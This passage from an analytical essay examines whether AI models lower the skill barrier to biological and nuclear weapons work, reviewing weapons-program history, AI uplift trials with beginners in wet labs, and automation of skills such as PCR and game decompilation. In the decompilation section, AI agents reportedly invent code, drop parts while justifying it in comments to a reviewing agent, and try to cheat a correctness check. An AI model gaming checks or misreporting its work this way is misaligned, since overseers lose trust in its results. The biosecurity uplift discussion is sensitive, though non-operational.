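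Brent and McKelvey's main example of an untrained person who managed difficult technical work is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. He also kept detailed notes, partly to instruct others. The notes show that he had to choose between conflicting advice, make do with what he had and work out why things had gone wrong, rather than just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complicated than the biological laboratory work that concerns them.

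Breivik's case shows that such work can be done without a teacher or a degree. He still needed tacit skill, which his notes describe him acquiring through trial and error, as whole countries did with the centrifuge. His is also a single case, studied because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up left fewer records. And he was working with chemicals, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers more stable and predictable than living organisms.

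Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding task in virology and found that all three gave accurate guidance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their guidance is probably better now, which is the direction that worries Brent and McKelvey. They did not test what a beginner could do with the models in a wet lab, but researchers have since run trials with beginners.

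Jia and colleagues at SecureBio make a more moderate argument. They accept that some skills take years to learn, but argue that some dangerous projects don't need them. They rank skills from routine work to expert judgment.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Routine manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
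| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Around 7,500 students, some still in high school, enter the international genetic engineering competition iGEM each year, and some amateurs have built laboratories at home. Many procedures also work despite a fair number of mistakes.

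The SecureBio team based the times in the ranking on its members' experience, about 60 years of laboratory work in total, not on an experiment. The times are plausible and agree surprisingly well with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence. The ranking gives months to years for adapting a procedure to a new place, which took three years at Stepnogorsk.

The figures on degrees and students show that basic skill is widespread, so a shortage of it cannot protect anyone for long. But most of these people learned in equipped laboratories, with a teacher to ask when something went wrong. The figures are also weak evidence of whether basic skill is enough to cause serious harm. Readers have to rely on the judgment of Jia and colleagues for that, and biosecurity researchers have good reason not to publish the details that would let outsiders check it.

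### Her reply to the critics

In a 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips. Her criticism applies to arguments like Brent and McKelvey's, though the article does not name them. She argues that even a person with perfect instructions must learn to carry them out and adapt them to local conditions.

She adds that beginners cannot tell good advice from bad, and there is some support for this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the advice AI models gave beginners during a 2025 trial and found that it was often wrong. But they also found that newer models gave more accurate advice, so this part of her reply is getting weaker. Her point about practice does not depend on the quality of the advice. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from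 hands-on mentors and would not get them from reading the entire internet.

How much the narrow definition matters depends on the size of the project. Communal knowledge was essential to a Soviet program with thousands of people at many sites, since nobody could understand the whole program. One or two people working alone would lack a team's help, but they would not have to rebuild a large organization's communal knowledge unless they wanted a weapon that only a large organization can make.

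Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that her critics look only at the first stage, obtaining or designing a biological agent. She argues that an agent is not yet a weapon. Later stages need different specialists, and work that succeeded in one stage can fail in the next, as sometimes happened in both the American and Soviet programs.

She had seen experts forget this. Soon after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said of course they could. She then asked him to describe the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, until he concluded that it was not so simple after all. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

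These veterans first answered that the work was easy, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating the difficulty to flatter themselves. But her follow-up question changed the subject slightly by leading the scientist through every stage of a full weapons program, the kind of project he knew. Someone with a less ambitious goal might not need all of those stages.

### A military weapon or a cruder harm

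Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is mostly about weapons that an army could store, aim and rely on, while Jia and colleagues are concerned with the simplest way to do harm. They could both be right, since a dependable weapon may take a large organization many years even if a trained person could do something terrible with much less.

In 2016, well before the argument about AI, Hymans's main criticism of *Barriers to Bioweapons* (in Eden and colleagues) was that it never states what counts as success. Nuclear researchers can at least use the first test explosion as a rough measure. He pointed out that mass killing may be an easier goal than military use, because someone who only wants to kill people does not need the predictable effects that a military wants, or need to spare their own troops.

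His example was a 1979 accident in which anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. He thought the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Yet by the book's account, the Soviet Union began large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s, so the program nearly caused a catastrophe years before it had what its generals wanted.

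The Sverdlovsk accident shows that a program can become very dangerous long before it has a usable weapon. It does not show how much skill that takes, or that beginners could cause such harm, because the facility belonged to one of the largest weapons programs in history, which had decades of experience.

The results of other programs also look different when judged against their aims. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts South Africa's program as a failure, but Hymans notes that its main task was to supply weapons for assassinations and that death squads used them extensively. The American program failed to produce weapons that suited the military's plans, but Egert suggests that the plans and the program may never have matched. Neither result is good evidence that the scientists lacked the skill to do harm.

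Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence on the other side, because it wanted mass casualties more than military precision and still failed. The book leaves out a primitive program by followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon, which Egert thought would have made an interesting contrast with the Soviet program. Without cases like it, the sample consists mostly of ambitious projects, which need more skill.

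Five cases are too few to settle how much each cause contributed. The three smaller programs all combined weak expertise with secrecy and poor management, so we can't tell what would have happened if only one of these had been different. The five cases also include only programs that investigators and historians know about. All of them began in the twentieth century, before many of the techniques and kits that biologists now use existed.

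The evidence is strongest for large state programs, where missing skill caused delays of years even when money and documents were plentiful. For small groups with cruder aims, the evidence is little more than the case of Aum, whose staff were beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes beginners from trained civilian scientists and from people who have worked on weapons. She expects trained civilian scientists to learn faster than beginners, though she thinks they might still need years. Brent and McKelvey complain that safety tests pay too little attention to what AI can do for people who already have some skill. Far more people have such skill now than in Aum's time, and Aum's failure is a poor guide to what they could do.

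## How did earlier techniques stop needing skilled hands?

Laboratories and factories now use many techniques that once depended on a few skilled people. These techniques give some idea of what removes a skill barrier, but they are a biased sample, because people pay less attention to the many skills that are still hard to learn.

### PCR and laboratory kits

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times so there is enough to study. Kary Mullis invented it in 1983, and laboratories now use it for DNA fingerprinting and medical tests. At first, according to Dennis, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later standardized the procedure and built much of it into a machine.

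PCR stopped needing skilled hands because biologists changed its chemistry as well as automating it. The original enzyme broke down in the heat of each cycle, so someone had to keep adding more. A heat-resistant enzyme made this unnecessary, which helped make the PCR machine practical.

Dennis notes that users still need training on their own laboratory's machine. They also have to choose which stretch of DNA to copy, keep stray DNA out of the sample and recognize a false result.

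Ready-made kits also reduced the skill needed for smaller jobs, such as extracting DNA from a sample. Biologists used to mix their own solutions and learned from experience which batches to distrust. A kit comes with numbered instructions and solutions the manufacturer has mixed and tested, so a new student can often get a usable result quickly. But a student who has only used the kit may not know what each solution does, which makes it hard to fix a poor result or handle an unusual sample.

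### Cyclotrons

Ernest Lawrence developed the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles along a spiral path, at Berkeley in the early 1930s. His group published many papers about it, and he described it in his Nobel lecture, but Dennis writes that early builders elsewhere often could not make one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, hired a Berkeley graduate to build a cyclotron in Washington. Tuve wanted to be sure of success, so his choice is weaker evidence that such help was necessary than the failures of builders who lacked it.

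A company can now buy a synchrotron, a later type of accelerator, for industrial work such as making computer chips. It doesn't need anyone who could build one, but it does need trained operators, reliable power and someone who can repair it. The London Review of Books' *Wasting Assets* makes the same point about a washing machine, which is useless if the electricity fails or a key part breaks and nobody can mend it. Manufacturers sell only fairly standard accelerators, and physicists still design the largest research machines one at a time, with large expert staffs.

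### Machine tools

Machinists traditionally shaped metal by turning handwheels to guide a cutting tool. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded by the US Air Force, demonstrated a milling machine that moved according to numbers punched into a tape. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were slow and difficult to cut by hand. With this method, called numerical control, a second factory could make the same part by running the same tape.

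Engineers had also tried record-playback, in which a machine recorded the movements as a machinist made one part, then repeated them. Nobody had to put the skill into words or numbers. Numerical control became the standard instead, and it required a programmer to work out every movement in advance.

The programmer had to understand how metal behaves under a cutting tool. The machine operator still had to clamp the workpiece properly, notice when a tool was wearing out and stop the machine if a cut sounded wrong. Factories have since automated some of these tasks too.

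### Rebuilding video games with AI

In a recent case from software, the change came much faster. Companies usually sell a game as machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read, and keep their programmers' source code private. Hobbyists "decompile" old games, recreating source code from the machine code, so that they can modify the games, preserve them or run them on new devices. The strictest kind is *matching* decompilation, in which the new source code must produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte.

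In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) reported that decomp.dev, a website for video game reverse engineering projects, was closing. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that the latest AI models, with human guidance and code review, had made the work much faster. The projects used to need close collaboration between people with different skills, so AI appears to have replaced some of the group's shared knowledge as well as individual skill.

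TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives three reasons for the sudden progress in decompiling games. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games, and AI was mostly finishing the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. The tools for reading and comparing machine code had also matured. Finally, matching decompilation has a pass-or-fail test, so an AI agent can spend hours writing code, comparing the result with the original and trying again, without a person to grade each attempt.

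*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes one developer's three-month project to rebuild a shooting game without such a test. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, three AI agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

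The code was very readable but did not do what the original did, although this progress had convinced Heumann that the work was good. The agents had invented some of the logic and removed parts as unnecessary. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through because the other agents had written comments justifying them. Heumann concluded that he had never properly defined "correct", and decided to add an automatic check that compared each function with the original.

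According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first tried to cheat the check. By October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions.

The project still needed someone who understood decompilation. Heumann spent much of the first month adjusting the setup, and wrote a long set of instructions that the agents had to reread every hour. He also had to realize that a game could run and still be wrong. Encounter complained that people with little more than an AI subscription were rushing out barely functional versions of games that volunteers were still working on. AI has removed most of the labor from this work, but someone still has to check the result or build a test for it.

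### Four conditions that helped

The older techniques had four things in common that made black-boxing easier:

- **A stable procedure.** A manufacturer can build a step into a machine only if what works today will also work next month in another building.
- **Many users.** Thousands of laboratories wanted PCR, so they could share the cost of developing the machine.
- **A seller.** A company that wants repeat business has a reason to fix faults, train customers and replace bad batches.
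- **Quick feedback.** A biologist knows the same day whether a PCR run has copied any DNA, and a machinist can measure a part as soon as it is finished.

These conditions are not strict requirements. Accelerators had far fewer buyers than PCR machines and still became commercial products, although it took decades.

The software case departs further from the pattern. AI companies built general-purpose models for a huge number of other customers, without setting out to automate game decompilation, and the models turned out to be good at it too. Automating a rare skill may therefore no longer require a market for that skill. Quick feedback still mattered at least as much as it had for the older techniques.

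### Unwritten, or not worth writing down?

Economists have a related dispute about why so much know-how stays unwritten. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that their colleagues were using "tacit" for anything that nobody had written down.

Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, writes that they divided knowledge into what people have already put into words, what they could put into words but haven't, and what nobody could. They dismissed the last kind as "not very interesting" and concentrated on know-how that people could write down. They argued that whether anyone writes it down depends on the costs and benefits.

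Writing knowledge down takes the most effort at the start, because people have to agree on concepts and terms before they can write anything useful. Someone then has to keep the document up to date, but each extra reader adds almost no work. Kimble cites two other economists, Cohendet and Steinmueller, who suggest that writing things down is most worthwhile for a stable activity, such as a physical process, and less so for skills that depend on constantly changing relationships between people. This would help explain why stability and a large number of users mattered so much to PCR.

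Cowan and colleagues also suspected that many studies had overestimated tacit knowledge. Researchers may know their written rules so well that they never look at them, and a visitor would assume that they were relying on unwritten skill. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, calls this a "displaced codebook", which outsiders cannot easily find. The warning is fair for studies that rely on watching experts, but it doesn't fit Collins's laser builders very well, because even the people with a working laser didn't know which of its features mattered.

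In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) objected that any discussion of writing knowledge down must separate knowing facts about the world from knowing how to do something. They also thought that people can rarely put a whole body of knowledge into words without losing something, and that doing so is not always progress.

Mina (2010), in *Knowledge and the Evolving Economy*, restates their critique and adds that the reader must already know enough to interpret the text. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, which first tried to record its employees' knowledge by concentrating on how it thought they should do their work, and overlooked practical know-how that later turned out to be vital.

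The critics are right that a written description of a skill is not the skill itself, and this matters most for somatic knowledge. But Cowan and colleagues have the better argument about weak tacit knowledge. Chick sexers worked for decades before anyone thought it worth the trouble to write their one-page sheet. Much laboratory know-how may be unwritten for the same reason, and if so, making it easier to record will leave less of it tacit.

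Bartholomaei describes the view of two economists, Foray and Steinmueller, that new technology is creating ways to record and reproduce human skills that nobody has written down. Record-playback machine tools were an early attempt at this. If such methods work well, even a skill that can't be put into words could be automated.

### What weapons work lacks and what it inherits

The most specialized weapons tasks meet few of the four conditions. Even the United States had at most about 50 nuclear weapons designers, who would have been a tiny readership for a manual and too small a market for a commercial product.

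Feedback is also slow and expensive. Dennis reports that between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were meant to check designers' computer programs rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often happy if a result was within 25% of their prediction. A country that cannot test lacks this check. Dennis thinks that even if Iran developed the parts for a bomb by itself, it would not know whether the device worked without a test.

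According to Dennis, A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a "turn-key" system for producing nuclear weapons, the closest anyone seems to have come to offering a whole weapons program as a product. Libya already had advanced Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could operate, and it would have depended on Khan for all the skills needed to assemble a bomb. Dennis adds that Khan might have been willing to sell slightly defective equipment. A government buying illegally has few of the protections of an ordinary customer, who can complain, sue or go to a competitor.

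Biological weapons work has often lacked a stable procedure. A kit could not have replaced the three years of experiments at Stepnogorsk, because the difficulty came partly from the plant itself.

But some of the work of building a weapon is not specialized. Dennis points out that newcomers to nuclear weapons need skills from many older fields, including metallurgy and electronics, and programs have always drawn on civilian life for these. Many physicists who grew up in America between the wars had been radio amateurs. The hobby had taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and diagnose faults, which helped prepare them for wartime work.

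Today, a weapons program can replace some of the equivalent skills with machines and kits that companies developed for hospitals, universities and factories. Civilian customers have paid for the development and found most of the faults. The centrifuges Kemp studied became easier to build in much the same way.

The need for expertise therefore tends to fall first in the steps that weapons work shares with civilian work. How much of it remains depends on how much of the project is specialized. General-purpose AI could also help with some steps too rare to have their own market. Judging by the software case, it would help most where the builder can check the result quickly and with few resources.

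### Was biology de-skilled?

In the 2000s, synthetic biologists set out to make biology more like engineering, with standard pieces of DNA that people could combine without understanding each one in detail. Some security analysts concluded that dangerous work would soon take little skill. In 2014, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris called this de-skilling a myth.

Revill and Jefferson reached a more moderate conclusion at about the same time. They found a "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge and said that information and communications technology in particular had contributed to it. This is plausible, since a biologist can now watch a technique on video or ask a stranger abroad a question, whereas the laser builders had to telephone or visit. But Revill and Jefferson also argued that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge will misunderstand the difficulties of past weapons programs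 and may misjudge the present threat.

"Partial erosion" also describes PCR and the kits fairly well. Individual techniques became much easier, but planning an experiment, adapting it and working out why it failed still take experience, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The early forecasts were too sweeping, but they were right about the direction. The extent of the change is harder to judge, because "erosion" covers many skills and nobody has a common scale for measuring them.

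Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, suggests that the need for skilled hands could keep shrinking. She thinks physical laboratory work is hard to automate, but notes that biologists are trying to automate it for good reasons, including safety and more reproducible results. Civilian research could therefore lower the barrier to weapons work without anyone intending it.

She also quotes a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI tools for biology "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks and barriers" between a design on a computer and a result in the laboratory. That finding was about software for biological design. AI that coaches a person at the bench, or controls a robot there, is meant to reduce those bottlenecks.

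## Can AI teach hands-on skill to a beginner?

AI models have so far helped beginners much more with biology problems on a computer than with work at the bench. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. Uplift is fairly cheap to test on a computer, but testing it in a wet lab, where people handle real samples and liquids, is slow and expensive, and few researchers have done it.

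### What a tutor can pass on

Weak tacit knowledge should be the easiest kind for an AI tutor to supply, because a beginner can ask a chatbot for the details that written instructions leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which non-experts tried to write instructions for a demanding virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The test assessed written instructions, which someone would still have to carry out.

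Text is a poor way to teach somatic tacit knowledge, because a pupil needs to see a movement, try it, and have somebody notice what went wrong. A video can demonstrate the movement but can't respond to the pupil's attempt. An AI model connected to a camera could, in principle, do both. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models in mid-2025 began to outperform experts at answering beginners' questions about laboratory photographs, such as whether a sample was contaminated. Answering these questions takes visual judgement more than manual skill.

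Communal tacit knowledge is even harder to teach, because a beginner working alone has no team to share it with. The trials so far have tested people working alone.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

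Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. A random draw then gave 77 people access to AI and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The models had no safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organizers told them what to produce but not how. They had to find a method, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help or study at home. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

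Three of the trial's five tasks were core tasks, which represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants worked with a low-risk virus. The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

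| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, which here meant growing human cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it.

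This is fairly weak evidence. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance, and they used a one-sided test, which makes a benefit easier to detect. They also left out people who dropped out, which makes the two groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

The internet group's result may matter more for the expertise barrier. Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends on clean handling and on recognizing healthy cells by eye. Yet 55% of these beginners managed it without a mentor or AI. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed, and they acknowledge that this challenges the assumption that the task's tacit knowledge would make it difficult. A motivated beginner with videos, supplies and several weeks to practice seems able to learn at least some hands-on skill.

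Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

AI also seemed to help people get further, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The AI group also requested its first supplies sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

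Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison is slightly unfair to AI because participants could divide their questions among several models. Hong and colleagues still suggest that watching a demonstration may teach clean handling, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

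Using AI more did not seem to help. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that in its internal studies beginners with AI could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and heavier users were more likely to succeed. It has released few details of these studies, and the heavier users may simply have been more persistent.

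### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Active Site points out that with numbers this small, one or two lucky people could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Outside experts also expected higher success rates and a larger benefit from AI than the trial found. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect.

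The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 AI models could turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, far more than four of the 77 would have finished.

It is harder to say what the 144 failures mean for someone outside a trial. The sessions added up to 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work. A determined person could spend much longer, study in the evenings and ask other people for advice. But the trial was also easier in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA work, and they caution that the results don't show that a beginner could complete a whole project.

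The results of a trial like this depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. One of its authors, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them see what had gone wrong. People may use AI better as they get used to it, or as companies build better tools around it. If so, the trial's results understate how much the same models could eventually help a beginner.

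Such trials are also out of date almost as soon as they end. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The METR essay recommends running a large trial about every six months to check whether cheaper computer tests still give realistic results.

### Failures that began on a computer

According to the trial's records, 60 people in the AI group requested supplies for the DNA task and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. At first, this looked like clear evidence that most participants had a good plan but lacked the hands-on skill to carry it out.

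Rodriguez and colleagues found in their November 2026 reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND that many of the 56 had never had a workable plan. The records counted a request as correct if it included the right supplies, even if the person had also asked for others. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 33 had used the right combination, and 29 of those had also chosen a suitable method. Only these 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

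Choosing the combination and the method was entirely computer work and needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be especially useful for this, but the conversations between participants and the models contained a lot of wrong advice.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% rate based on the original count of 56. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The real number would probably have been lower, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may have been more careful or able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done, and say only that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%.

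The other 17 people had a workable plan but still failed. Some may have lacked hands-on skill, while others may have found the right plan too late. The 41% describes only the AI group, so it does not measure uplift.

The researchers were not entirely neutral. Mak, who co-wrote the reanalysis, also co-wrote SecureBio's essay on the "myth" of the tacit knowledge barrier, and colleagues at RAND have made a similar argument. But the notebooks are better evidence of what people did at the bench than the original records, and they show that missing manual skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed.

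Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions much better, which beginners are especially likely to ask.

That prediction is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a comparable wet-lab trial with 2026 models. Better advice would give more beginners a workable plan, but judging by the 29 who already had one, many would still fail at the lab work, at least in the time the trial allowed.

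### A pilot with ten people

The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos has also tested whether AI can help beginners with biology. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and gave them a three-day task common in biological research. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, a text-based AI model.

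Three of the five people with AI succeeded at their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The total for the other group is unclear, because the paper reports that one more person succeeded, which would make two, but then gives the total as three. In groups of five, one person's result makes a large difference. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot didn't test whether beginners could manage alone.

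The pilot's observations are more useful than its numbers. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could process video and speak. Most found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also had trouble with the laboratory's equipment, and often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text model that replaced it seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

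A model may have information about how a type of machine generally works but none about the particular machine on the bench, as with the imaginary red button. A colleague from the same laboratory would have pointed to the right button.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should focus on how people use AI, and where it helps or misleads them, instead of aiming for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in ability and motivation for a small trial to give a reliable number. This is sensible advice for a pilot with ten people. But governments that want to know whether AI has made a dangerous task easier will still need reliable numbers, and the Active Site trial suggests that getting them will require very large groups.

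### Much better answers, not always from the beginner

The uplift is much larger when people only have to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 beginners. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

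The blog post *Novice Uplift?* notes that beginners' accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17% with AI, so most of their answers were still wrong. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this does not show that the beginners had reached an expert's level.

AI models working alone often did better than beginners using AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people didn't know how to use the models well. Beginners may also have rejected correct answers they didn't understand, or mixed them with their own mistakes. On a computer task, a user could avoid the problem by leaving more of the work to the model. In a lab, someone still has to do the work by hand unless a robot does it.

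The participants in this study and in the Active Site trial used AI models of about the same generation, so the difference between a fourfold benefit and one of about 1.4 times probably has more to do with the tasks than with the quality of the models. Because the two figures measure different things, their ratio doesn't show how much of the barrier is tacit knowledge. But they do show that a model's test scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it in a laboratory.

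### Putting an expert's methods into words

The models in these trials could use only what they had learned in training or could find online, so they lacked the know-how that experts have never written down. An AI model might be able to work out some of it by studying what experts do, much as Biederman and Shiffrar worked out part of the chick sexer's skill from his marks on photographs.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave an AI model, GPT-4o, real conversations in which a child had made a mistake, together with the replies of inexperienced tutors and the replies expert teachers would have given. They asked the model to infer the steps the experts followed. For comparison, they used three steps that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors.

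They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave each group different guidance, or none. After seeing a few examples, each person wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o rated how useful, caring and human the replies were, and Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample to check its ratings. People who had seen the steps that the AI model inferred from the conversations scored closer to the experts than those who had seen the experts' own account.

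The model had learned mostly how the experts communicated with the children. A good teacher might do this without thinking to mention it in an interview. The model's guidance worked best when it could study the conversations and choose the number of steps. It did less well when it had to rely on its general training, so the recordings of expert behavior were important.

The study is good evidence that a skill may be explainable even if an expert fails to explain it. It applies less directly to laboratory work, because a transcript captures nearly all of a tutor's skill but would leave out the physical handling of cells. The study also measured how good the replies looked, and did not test whether children learned more mathematics.

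An AI model also needs many examples to learn from. Cho and colleagues had 700 tutoring conversations. Companies could record ordinary laboratory skills on that scale, because many people use them every day. Very few people have designed a nuclear weapon or produced a biological one, and governments keep any records of that work secret. A state could use this method to preserve the skills of its own weapons scientists, but an outsider would have little material to train a model on.

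### Coaching by headset

A headset can record the movements that a transcript leaves out. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one in a Harvard clean room for making tiny electronic devices. Experts wore the headset while they worked, and it recorded what they saw and, in some cases, where they looked and how they moved their hands. Software matched each recording to a step in the written procedure. When a beginner wore the headset, AI agents followed her work, displayed the next step and warned her about mistakes.

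Beginners who had only the manual hesitated, made mistakes and often failed to finish. Those with the headset worked about as productively as a typical experienced user. In one task, they coated a surface with a film of the required thickness on their first try. Lin and colleagues suggest that their system could shorten training from months or years to hours.

This claim is too strong for the evidence. A manual is a weak comparison, since a beginner would normally also have videos or a chatbot. Several members of the team worked for UltraReality Technology, a private company. Much of the headset's help was information about which step came next and which settings to use, which is closer to weak tacit knowledge than to somatic skill. The work also took place in one facility, where the researchers had already mapped the room and recorded experts using its machines, whereas a person building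 a laboratory in secret would have no experts to record.

Lin and colleagues measured how well people worked while the headset was guiding them. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, warns against confusing such performance with learning. It recommends testing whether people remember the skill later, can apply it to a new case and can manage without the glasses. *Self++* (2026), which proposes a design for AI guidance in headsets, recommends that the guidance fade as the learner improves, so that the learner doesn't depend on it permanently.

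AI may lower the expertise barrier without teaching anyone a lasting skill, because someone who can do a task only while wearing a headset can still get it done. Legitimate researchers also sometimes need a skill only briefly. Some of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) had taught themselves practical skills that proved useful for only one experiment. Lasting skill matters more when the work continues for years or conditions change, as they did at Stepnogorsk, because the recorded procedure may no longer fit.

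The same interviews suggest that a coach that constantly intervenes would be unpopular. The scientists wanted to talk to an AI assistant while their hands were busy and to see instructions on a large screen, but they mostly wanted it to stay in the background unless they were about to make a serious mistake. Volunteers at Los Alamos likewise found the talking version of ChatGPT distracting.

### Lessons from surgery

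Surgical training provides better evidence on hands-on skill, because researchers have compared AI tutors with human experts. Students practice on a simulator that measures how they move their instruments. One widely studied system scores their performance every 0.2 seconds, from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), and can give spoken advice while they work.

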